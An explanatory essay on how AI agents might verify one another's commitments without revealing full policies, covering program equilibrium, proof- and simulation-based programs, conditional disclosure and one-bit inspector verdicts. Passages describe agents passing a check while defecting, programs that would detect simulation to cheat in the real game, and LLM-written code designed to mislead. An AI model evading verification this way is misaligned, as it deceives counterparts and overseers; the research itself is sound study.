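# Third-party verification of AI agents' commitments without disclosing their full policies

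## What does reading each other's source code achieve, and what does it expose?

An AI agent that bargains, trades or shares resources for a person or organisation (its principal) will regularly meet other agents doing the same for someone else. Both principals often gain if their agents cooperate, but each loses if its own agent cooperates and the other cheats, so it would help if each side could check the other's promises. Software makes an unusual kind of check possible, because one program can read another. An agent that has its counterpart's policy, the full rule by which the counterpart turns observations into actions, can work out what the counterpart will do before committing to anything. But the policy may also contain things the counterpart's principal has good reason to keep private, such as costs, methods and weak points.

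Third-party verification is a proposed alternative to disclosing an agent's full policy. An inspector would examine the policy in private and publish only a verdict, in the simplest case a pass or fail on one stated promise. Whether a verdict can replace full disclosure depends on what full disclosure achieves. Researchers have studied that question since the 1980s, recently under the names program equilibrium and open-source game theory.

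### A dilemma that a checkable promise can solve

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a version in which two programmers, A and B, each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use (cooperate) or keep it closed (defect). Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The payoffs below, with A's listed first, have this structure.

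| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A and B choose at the same moment, play once and never meet again. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, which is what game theorists mean when they say that defection dominates. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states that this problem arises whenever defecting alone yields more than mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation more than mutual defection, and mutual defection more than cooperating alone.

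A binding conditional commitment changes this, but merely announcing "I will cooperate" does not. If A binds itself to cooperate exactly when B cooperates, and B can verify that, then B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it will cooperate. Commerce already uses such commitments. The working paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions legal contracts, in which each party's duty to perform depends on the other's, and shops that promise to match a competitor's price.

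Contracts need a court to enforce them, though, and they can also be circular. B would like to make the same promise as A, but then each one's action depends on the other's.

### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz dealt with both problems by changing what the players choose. Each player submits a program. Each program receives the text of the other program as its input, and then both run and output an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. (The set-up takes for granted that the program a player shows is the program that runs. On paper this costs nothing.)

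The construction relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the deviator earns at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma ends in mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz introduced the name and the general theory, but others, including McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, had already found the same program, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) points out.

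The general result is a folk theorem, one of a family of results in game theory about what players can sustain by threatening to punish. A player's guaranteed minimum is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player replies as well as possible. In the table above it is 1, since a hostile counterpart defects and the best reply is to defect too. Under the theorem, a set of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce those payoffs by some choice of strategies, including randomised ones, and every player gets at least their guaranteed minimum.

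The proof extends the copy-matching trick. Everyone submits the same text, which lists an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. Each program compares the other texts with its own. If they all match, it plays its agreed strategy, and if player 2's text differs, it plays the punishment for player 2.

Under the theorem, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, because if both players submit "always defect", neither can gain by switching alone. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld describes a lopsided equilibrium in which one program always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. Each program defects if the other player submits anything else. With the payoffs used here, the player who always cooperates earns 1.8 on average and the other earns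 3.8. The first player still has no reason to switch programs, since doing so would bring 1 at most. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes will arise, and Oesterheld reports "very mixed feelings" about it because many of the outcomes it permits are bad for somebody.

A more immediate weakness of copy-matching is that the two texts must be identical. An extra space breaks the match, and so does writing the same rule in a different order, as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that if one player writes in Python and the other in C++, their programs will defect against each other. Two principals can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but if they build their agents separately, with different costs and methods written into them, they are very unlikely to produce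 the same file.

### Judging behaviour instead of text

One repair, introduced in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Differences in spacing and variable names no longer matter, because the proof concerns what the counterpart does. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, the program cooperates only when the counterpart will too, so it never gets the payoff of 0.

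Two such programs cooperate when they meet, though this result is much less obvious. Each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, so it looks as if both must search in vain for a proof and then defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members were asked over several talks, around 95 per cent guessed that the programs would defect.

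Both programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of P existed, each program's search would find it and each program would cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both searches therefore find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

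The original argument allowed searches of unlimited length, which no real computer can carry out. Critch proved a version in which the programs check only proofs up to a fixed number of characters. The programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if their code or limits differ.

The direction of the burden of proof matters a good deal. The mirror image of this program cooperates unless it can prove that its counterpart will defect. Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of it defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier. The argument is the same, with cooperation and defection swapped. They left open what happens when the mirror image meets the original. Duclaux and colleagues showed that, in a specific proof system, the original defects while the mirror image cooperates and gets nothing. They wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a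 computer checks every step of a proof.

A program of this kind cooperates only when it can verify that its counterpart will too, so it defects against a counterpart that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to verify. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, observe that if the counterpart is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

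A program can also run its counterpart to see what it does. If both programs simply do this, the process never finishes, because A simulates B, which simulates A, which simulates B again. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2018) avoids this loop by having each program cooperate with a small probability ε without looking at its counterpart. Otherwise, the program runs the counterpart, with itself as the counterpart's input, and copies the result. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates because of the ε rule, and each program above it copies that cooperation. The chain is about 1/ε runs long on average, or roughly 20 runs for ε = 0.05. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that opens with cooperation and then repeats the opponent's last move.

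If ε is too large, cheating pays. Against this program an unconditional defector earns 1 + 4ε, which stays below 3 as long as ε is under one half. An occasional defector is harder to deter. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with probability p, drawing fresh random numbers in each run. It then earns

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

on average. Full cooperation (p = 1) gives 3, and nothing beats it so long as ε is at most one third. For a milder dilemma in which temptation pays 4, Oesterheld gives a limit of two thirds.

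A program can simulate a counterpart by running it, without understanding it, so the method works on a neural network as well as on readable code. With a third player, however, the process might never stop, because each program would have to simulate two others and each simulation would start almost two more on average. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines how deep the simulations go. They showed that simulation can then reach nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows. They also proved that simulation without shared randomness cannot reach all the outcomes the theorem allows.

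Oesterheld showed that the proof-searching program, two variants of it and the simulating program also all cooperate with one another if ε is small enough. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of them. This is encouraging for independently built agents, but the result covers only a two-by-two game and programs a few lines long.

### What language models do with open code

For a long time, there were few agents on which to test source-code reading. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that modern agents mostly keep their policies in neural networks, and another agent can't interpret millions of numerical weights. They propose writing policies as ordinary source code and letting language models interpret it.

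In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can play games in which players can read each other's source code. They first took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the answers by running the programs. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time on the original code and 84.2 per cent after they removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was evidently following the logic and not just recognising famous strategies by name. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

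In the writing half, the model Kimi K2 played both sides. In each of ten stages it wrote a Python program for each player, and the two programs then played ten rounds with the same payoffs as in the table above. Each program could read the other's current code as it ran. Before writing the next program, the model saw its opponent's code from the previous stage and the record of play so far. The researchers gave the players one of three goals: to maximise their own score, to maximise it cooperatively and without deception, or to maximise it with deception where that helped. They ran each pairing ten times, and did the same for the Coin Game. In that game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

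Players with the cooperative goal lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types, and the deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated an evolutionary contest in which the types that earn more become more common. The plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. Open code made cooperation possible here but did not guarantee it, much as the folk theorem predicts.

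However, the study is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it first appears, because every match lasted ten rounds and a program could punish defection by watching its opponent's moves. The programs drifted toward this approach. Their use of the opponent's code was highest in the first stage and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became shorter and simpler, and settled on variants of tit for tat. The experiment shows that language models can read strategic code well and respond to it. It provides less evidence about whether reading code can produce cooperation in a single encounter, where there are no earlier moves to watch.

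### What full disclosure costs

The same experiment gives some evidence of how else players use an opponent's code. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each new program with the one the opponent had disclosed in the stage before, and classified only 9.9 per cent of the new programs as independent of the opponent's code. Some copied the opponent's core logic, mostly those written for the cooperative goal. Others targeted a perceived weakness, most often those written for the deceptive goal. Players with the deceptive goal also wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead readers.

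In a game with public payoffs, that is about all an opponent can learn, but real principals have more to hide. Suppose a seller's agent accepts any offer at least 20 per cent above cost, which makes its lowest acceptable price 96. A buyer who reads the code can divide 96 by 1.2 and learn that the seller's cost is 80. If the buyer had been ready to open at 110, it will now offer only 96, leaving the seller 14 worse off. The seller may have disclosed the program only to back up a promise to deliver on time if the buyer pays on time, but this also revealed the pricing rule, which has nothing to do with that promise.

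Game theorists call this kind of private information, such as a player's costs, strength or valuation, the player's type. Di Giovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* notes that research on program equilibrium had neglected private information, and studies agents that can disclose it conditionally.

A competitor that reads the code can copy the method and use it, even if it never negotiates with the owner. For example, as Oesterheld remarks on AXRP, nobody wants competitors to know how their trading bot works. That secrecy, and the fact that one trader's gain is usually another's loss, make it harder to apply program equilibrium to automated trading, even though programs already make the decisions on both sides of many trades.

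An opponent can also search a disclosed policy for weaknesses. Anyone with a working copy can test it offline as often as they like, with invented offers, odd phrasings and artificial deadlines, until something produces a concession. They can then use that input in the real negotiation, where it looks like any other offer. This is a problem for the simulating programs described above, because they check for cooperation by running the counterpart, and a copy good enough for that check is also good enough to search for weaknesses.

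An agent could accept all of these drawbacks and still fail to convince anyone. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems might make believable promises, argues that systems built by large-scale training may stay about as opaque to one another as human brains are. Even an agent that rebuilt itself to be readable might have changed something in its surroundings first, and ruling that out would take a lot of resources. The essay considers using a trusted third party whose only job is to verify commitments.

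Disclosure can be partial, and Duclaux and colleagues treat the amount that each program sees of the other as something a designer can set. Three arrangements aim to let the counterpart learn that the commitment exists and little else. An inspector that both sides trust could read the policy in private and announce only whether it passes. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth, could let the agent's own side prove the claim without showing the policy to anyone. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that runs code sealed off from the machine's owner, could inspect the policy itself and sign a statement of which code it ran.

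## Can an agent disclose its secrets only to those who commit in return?

An agent might not need an inspector if it could show its private information only to counterparts that had already committed to using it in an agreed way. Di Giovanni and Clifton posted a theory of such exchanges in April 2022 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2023. Their agents need no trusted third party apart from a shared source of random numbers. The theory gives an upper bound on how well agents could cooperate if they could reveal everything about themselves and make unbreakable promises.

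### Bargaining over a hidden army

The motivating example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight. The winner takes the whole territory, worth 1, but both sides suffer losses from fighting. Country 1 does not know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong.

The original example uses symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and Country 1 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Country 2 is strong. A strong Country 2 then expects a payoff of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and a weak one expects 0.2.

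Country 1 has two sensible offers. An offer of 0.6 satisfies either type of opponent and leaves Country 1 with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 satisfies only a weak opponent. Country 1 then keeps 0.8 with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 it fights a strong army and expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. That averages 0.62, so it makes the low offer and a strong Country 2 goes to war. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, give the general condition. The low offer is better for Country 1 when the probability of a strong opponent is below

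(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂),

where p_S and p_W are the strong and weak armies' chances of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of war. Here the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

A war destroys 0.2 in total and happens 30 per cent of the time, so the average loss is 0.06. If both countries knew how strong the army was, they could avoid this loss by dividing the territory according to the likely result of a war. Suppose they agree to give Country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning minus 0.05.

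| | Country 1, on average | Strong Country 2 | Weak Country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Verified split | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Everyone gains, though this depends on the size of the deduction. Any deduction between 0.04 and 0.1 leaves nobody worse off than before. Di Giovanni and Clifton's version of the deal gives Country 2 its full chance of winning, which with these numbers would leave Country 1 with 0.58, less than it gets with no disclosure.

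The deal also depends on Country 1 being able to verify Country 2's strength. If Country 2 only had to announce its strength, a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong and get 0.65 instead of 0.25. Giving both types the same share would remove the reason to lie, but a strong Country 2 would need at least 0.6. That would leave Country 1 with at most 0.4, less than the 0.48 it would average by fighting both types.

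Country 2 could let inspectors from Country 1 assess its army, but in the example they would also find out which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 can launch a sneak attack whether or not the countries go to war. If it hits the weak point, it gains 0.1 and Country 2 loses 0.2, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.15. Guessing would lose Country 1 an average of 0.025, so it attacks only if an inspection has shown it where to strike. A strong Country 2 that let the inspectors in would receive an offer of 0.6, accept it, and then lose 0.2 to the attack. It does better by keeping them out and fighting.

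Di Giovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face similar problems. If an agent can prove something about itself only by sharing its source code, or all the parameters of a neural network that has no cleanly separated parts, it can't show its strength without also showing where it is vulnerable.

### Making disclosure part of the commitment

Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Country 2 shows everything if and only if Country 1 has committed to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone.

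Promises of this kind can easily become circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's, so no pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. In another example, two divorcing spouses each hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's reputations. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for either spouse than hiring a tough one, whatever the other spouse does, so both can hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate.

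A commitment device, such as the lawyer, is anything that fixes a player's action in advance according to the devices that others choose. Di Giovanni and Clifton add a second job. After learning its type, each player submits a device with two rules:

- The response rule chooses the player's action. It can depend on the other players' devices, on a shared random signal and on any types that the others have disclosed to this player.
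- The disclosure rule decides, separately for each other player, whether to show that player the type. It shows either the whole type or nothing.

Players submit their devices simultaneously, and the devices then determine what each player learns and does. A player can withhold their type but cannot misrepresent it. The theory also assumes that reading a device does not by itself reveal the submitting player's type.

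The main result is a folk theorem for games with private information. It has the same form as the one for program equilibrium, except that each player's guaranteed minimum now has to allow for what that player knows. Suppose player j has type t_j and a joint plan gives it an expected payoff of x_j(t_j). The other players must have a punishment plan τ, which can depend on their own types, such that for every type t_j

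x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, a_j, τ) | t_j].

Here a_j is player j's action, t is the list of everyone's types and u_j is player j's payoff. In words, player j, knowing its own type but not the others', cannot expect a higher payoff from its best reply to the punishment than from the agreed plan.

To prove that such a plan is an equilibrium, Di Giovanni and Clifton give each player an agreed device. If all players submit their agreed devices, each device discloses its player's type to everyone and plays that player's part of the plan. If player j submits anything else, the others still disclose their types to one another, but not to j, and they carry out the punishment. They can coordinate it because they know each other's types, and they don't need to know j's type because the same punishment works against all of j's types. Player j has to respond without knowing the others' types,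 so by the inequality above it gains nothing by deviating.

Conversely, every equilibrium must give each type at least its minimum. If one gave some type less, a player of that type could do better by submitting a device that ignored the others and played the best reply.

In the war example, Country 2's device discloses its strength and weak point only if Country 1's device guarantees both the split and restraint. If Country 1 submits anything else, Country 2 discloses nothing and rejects every offer, which leaves Country 1 with 0.48 on average instead of 0.63. If Country 2 deviates, Country 1 offers it nothing and they fight, so a strong Country 2 gets 0.6 instead of 0.65 and a weak one gets 0.2 instead of 0.25.

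### What verification and conditionality each add

Earlier theories contained some of these ideas. Kalai and colleagues proved their theorem for two-player games in which neither player has private information, but they noticed that choosing a device can communicate something. In their example, a treasure is at one player's home, at the other's, or at a third place. Each player knows only whether it is at their own home, and digging it up takes both of them. They can't talk, and without devices they meet at the treasure at most two-thirds of the time. Suppose instead that a player with the treasure at home chooses a "stubborn" device, which keeps them there. A player without it chooses a "flexible" device, which sends them to the stubborn player's home or, if both devices are flexible, to the third place. The players then always meet at the treasure.

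This works because both players want the treasure found. In the war example, by contrast, a weak Country 2 would choose whichever device a strong one chose. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) handles such conflicts by imposing a further condition on the payoffs, incentive compatibility, which means that no type can gain by posing as another. Players in Forges's model can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their types. The split of 0.65 for a strong country and 0.25 for a weak one fails the condition, so commitments alone cannot support it. Di Giovanni and Clifton can drop the condition because their players verify one another's types before carrying out the plan.

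*Definable and contractible contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) studies contracts that refer to other contracts. The 2009 working version gives the example of Pennsylvania, which exempts some out-of-state workers from its income tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. When players have private information, these contracts support fewer outcomes than a central authority could. Di Giovanni and Clifton attribute part of this gap to timing. The contracts can reveal a player's type and punish others who do not reveal theirs, but they reveal it unconditionally, so a player who has to punish someone has already given away its own secrets. In the war example, Country 1 would know the weak point before Country 2 found out that Country 1 had not promised to leave it alone.

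### When silence gives the secret away

Conditional disclosure would be unnecessary if private information were revealed anyway, as it is under some conditions. Suppose sellers have goods worth 100, 80, 60 or 40, each equally common, and any seller can prove its good's quality for free. A buyer who knows nothing about a good would pay the average, 70, so sellers with goods worth 100 or 80 do better by proving their quality. Buyers then expect a silent seller's good to be worth 60 or 40 and would pay 50, so sellers with goods worth 60 also prove their quality. Only sellers with goods worth 40 stay silent, and buyers can infer that value from their silence.

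Economists call this process unravelling. It would also prevent war in the example if Country 2 had no weak point. A strong Country 2 would prove its strength, and Country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness and offer 0.2. Country 1 would get the whole benefit of avoiding war. It would offer a strong opponent 0.6, exactly what that opponent expects from fighting, and its own average payoff would rise to 0.68. A strong Country 2 would gain nothing by disclosing, so in practice Country 1 might have to offer slightly more.

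The same reasoning applies to companies, governments and AI systems. If a check would demonstrably reveal nothing that its subject has a legitimate reason to hide, refusing it is evidence of guilt. For example, a cloud provider might claim that it does not train AI models on its customers' files. If a machine could examine the training data in private and output only whether the claim was true, the provider could no longer object that the check would expose its trade secrets, and customers would have good reason to be suspicious if it still refused.

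Most of the difficulty lies in the word "demonstrably". In the war example, the available inspection exposes the weak point, so strong and weak countries both refuse it. Country 1 learns nothing from a refusal and should still put the chance of a strong opponent at 30 per cent. If it took the refusal as proof of weakness, it would make the low offer, certain that this was safe, and end up at war three times in ten. The argument is stronger when a check reveals less beyond the promise itself, because honest parties then have fewer reasons to refuse.

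Di Giovanni and Clifton note earlier findings that unravelling can also fail when disclosure is expensive, or when the audience does not know whether a silent party has any evidence to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) examines a further problem, in which a party publicly commits to one test but can privately run more and choose which results to show. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the party could have run, and the party would gain by showing only some results, it does worse than it would if it could commit fully in advance.

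Agents can keep secrets even when proving them costs nothing and exposes no weak point. The workshop version describes an auction in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm's valuation of the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation and each bids half the square of it. A firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32, wins 80 per cent of the time and averages a net gain of 0.32. With conditional disclosure, the firms could reveal their valuations to each other, and the one with the higher valuation could then win with a tiny bid while the other bid nothing. The firm that values the prize at 0.8 would then average almost 0.64. A firm with a lower valuation would want to exaggerate it, so this arrangement also needs verification.

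### From abstract devices to programs

Like copy-matching programs, the devices in the folk theorem cooperate only with the exact counterparts they were designed for. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that responds to its counterparts' output. It extends Oesterheld's simulating program and, like that program, cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε.

The new program answers two kinds of call: an action call returns what the player will do, and a disclosure call returns which other players will see the player's type. To answer either, the program may have to simulate the other programs, which may simulate it in turn. All the programs at the same depth of simulation share one random number between 0 and 1. Each program can read the number for its own depth and the number for the next depth down, but not how deep it is. Its depth is hidden because a program that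 could detect when it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulations and cheat in the real game.

An action call works as follows:

1. If the next depth's number is at least ε, as it usually is, the program asks whether each counterpart discloses. If any of them does not, it punishes.
2. If they all disclose and its own number is below ε, it plays its part of the plan without further checks. If its own number is at least ε, it simulates the counterparts' actions, cooperates if they all cooperate and punishes otherwise.
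3. If the next depth's number is below ε, it runs shortened versions of the counterparts' disclosure calls, which stop as soon as they try to call another program. It cooperates if they all disclose and punishes otherwise.

A disclosure call reveals the player's type to everyone if its own number is below ε. Otherwise the program simulates the other players and discloses to all of them if they all disclose and cooperate. If they don't, it can still disclose to a player who discloses to it and joins the punishment. This lets the punishing players share the information they need while usually keeping it from the cheater.

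The simulations end when two successive random numbers fall below ε, which is certain to happen eventually. At that depth, every program discloses and cooperates without checking. At each level above, the programs observe this cooperation and cooperate too, up to the real game. This is possible because the programs share the random numbers, as in Cooper and colleagues' simulations.

Although this program is certain to end, it can take a long time. Two successive numbers below ε first appear after (1 + ε)/ε² depths on average, which is 420 for ε = 0.05, compared with about 20 for Oesterheld's program. With two players, most calls also trigger two more, so the number of calls roughly doubles at each depth and a straightforward run would usually never finish in practice. Storing and reusing the results at each depth would make the task manageable for copies of this program, but this might not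 be possible with an unfamiliar counterpart.

The unconditional cooperation also makes the program slightly exploitable. Di Giovanni and Clifton proved that a cheater can gain at most

δ = ū × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where ū is the largest payoff anyone can get in the game. The reasoning is that with probability at least (1 − ε)² neither of the first two depths cooperates unconditionally, and the cheater faces punishment. In the remaining cases it gets at most ū. If ū is 1, the limit is about 0.11 for ε = 0.05 and 0.02 for ε = 0.01, but the smaller ε raises the average depth to about 10,000.

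The real margin may be much smaller where punishment is severe. In the war example, Country 1 could get at most 1.1, by keeping the whole territory and hitting the weak point. At ε = 0.05, cheating would bring it at most 0.0975 × 1.1 + 0.9025 × 0.48, or about 0.54, well below the 0.63 it gets from the deal. But the program would still reveal the weak point to a cheating Country 1 about one time in twenty. It would also occasionally punish a counterpart that was going to cooperate, because the shortened calls can stop that counterpart's program too early.

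A program's source code may contain the player's type, in which case sharing the code discloses the secret before any condition applies. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, so that a player can share only the code for its strategy. Alternatively, copies of the agents could read each other inside a sealed box that lets out only the permitted answers and deletes everything else if a copy tries to send more. Di Giovanni and Clifton leave open how to build the program with machine learning, though they think learned strategies could replace its hard-coded decisions. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

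Later work has not removed this need for openness. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (Di Giovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) still assumes that programs can read one another's code precisely, and studies games without private information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) objects that revealing commitment strategies or source code may be impractical. In its alternative, each agent proposes an action, sees everyone's proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the environment enforces it. The agents never show their policies, but they all observe the same state of the world, so the method does not help when a fair deal depends on something only one side knows.

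### Disclosing less than everything

Conditional disclosure controls who learns a secret, but the parties that cooperate still learn all of it. After a successful deal, Country 1 knows exactly where Country 2's weak point is, and only its commitment prevents it from attacking. The game ends there, but real rivals meet again, and Country 1 can use what it learned in any later encounter that its commitment doesn't cover. An AI agent whose type includes its whole policy would likewise reveal its pricing rule and methods to every counterpart it cooperated with.

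In Di Giovanni and Clifton's model, disclosure harms an agent only if someone exploits it within the same game. Full disclosure is enough to reach every payoff in the folk theorem, so they could limit their devices to showing everything or nothing.

The workshop version also considers players who can disclose part of their type. If Country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it would not need conditional disclosure. Unravelling would lead it to reveal its strength, and the division of territory would depend only on that strength, so Country 2 would have no reason to lie about the weak point. Country 1 would still have to guess where to attack, and an attack based on a guess loses 0.025 on average.

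More generally, suppose players can make conditional commitments about their actions and can prove any part of their type, but cannot make disclosure conditional. Di Giovanni and Clifton show that the players can sustain a set of payoffs exactly when some joint plan produces it, everyone gets at least their guaranteed minimum, and nobody gains by lying about what remains hidden after unravelling. Their paper leaves open when unravelling reveals enough for efficient outcomes to meet these conditions.

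An independent inspector could make this partial disclosure possible. Country 1's own inspectors cannot assess Country 2's army without finding its weak point, but an independent inspector could see both the army's strength and its weak point and report only "strong" or "weak". Country 1 could then give 0.65 or 0.25 as agreed. Country 2 would not need a promise that Country 1 won't attack the weak point, because Country 1 would never learn where it was.

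Whether the report is voluntary can still matter. In another of Di Giovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors are camped on a mountain and are stronger the higher they are. An attacker offers to divide some disputed land and, if the village refuses, lands troops as close to the warriors as it can. The village wants the troops to land far from its homes at the foot of the mountain. It can disclose as much about the camp's position as it likes, but in one equilibrium it stays silent if the camp is in roughly the lowest 62 per cent of possible positions. The attacker then aims for an average spot, which is farther from the homes than the camp is, and demands all the land, and the two sides fight. For many of these positions, there is a peaceful division that makes the attacker better off and the village no worse off, and it depends only on the warriors' strength. A report on strength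 alone could therefore support that division, provided that the village agreed to the report as a condition of the deal and could not withhold it when the warriors were weak.

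## How much must a verdict reveal for cooperation to hold?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a one-bit verdict can be enough for cooperation to hold. Suppose an inspector privately examines each agent's policy and announces whether it passes. Each agent sees only the verdict on its counterpart before it acts. A policy therefore only has to specify an action for each verdict, which leaves four possibilities: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate after a pass and defect after a fail, or do the reverse. The inspector passes only the third, a simple conditional commitment.

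Suppose B submits that policy. The table shows what A gets from each of its options, using the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0).

| A's policy | Verdict on A | B's action | A's action | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after a pass, defect after a fail | Pass | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always cooperate | Fail | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
| Always defect | Fail | Defect | Defect | 1 |
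| Defect after a pass, cooperate after a fail | Fail | Defect | Defect | 1 |

A does best by submitting the same policy as B. The same is true for B, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though neither agent has read any of the other's code. The inspector judges each agent's rule, which is fixed before anyone acts, so the promises are not circular. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because if B always defects, A gets at most 1 whatever the inspector announces.

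Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, proved that one bit is enough in any two-player game. With a suitable signal of 0 or 1, players can sustain every outcome that they could sustain by reading each other's code in full. The signal is 0 only if the other player has submitted the agreed policy. Each policy plays its agreed part if the signal is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. The signal can be this short because the players agree in advance on which policies count as compliant, and the inspector can recognise those policies.

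### Verdicts that agents can evade

A different one-bit verdict can fail to sustain cooperation. Suppose the inspector tests only whether an agent's policy responds to its counterpart's verdict. Two of the four policies pass: the one that cooperates only after a pass and the one that cooperates only after a fail. If both agents submit the first, A can switch to the second, still pass, and defect while B cooperates. A then gets 5 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

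Duclaux and colleagues developed a general theory of this problem, which uses a transparency map to describe the information one program receives about another. For each program the counterpart might submit, the map gives the belief the first program receives, as a probability for every possible program. Under full transparency, the belief puts probability 1 on the program the counterpart actually submitted. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the counterpart submits. A verdict falls between these extremes. In the first example, a pass identifies the counterpart's policy with certainty, while a fail leaves three possibilities.

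A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what its counterpart observes. More exactly, take any program π that the player might submit, any belief μ that the program might receive and any action x. There must be another program ρ that

1. gives the counterpart the same belief as π does, and
2. plays x when it receives μ.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which nobody chooses a program at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no player gains by switching alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only one is mutual defection, so in this case the inspector doesn't change the outcome.

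Suppose two programs form an equilibrium, but A would do better with some other action, given what B is doing. Since A has undetectable deviations, it can submit a program that plays the better action and looks the same to B. B's program then receives the same belief and acts as before, so A gains by switching, which contradicts the equilibrium. The same argument applies to B, so the two actions are best replies to each other and form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their input and always play the equilibrium actions.

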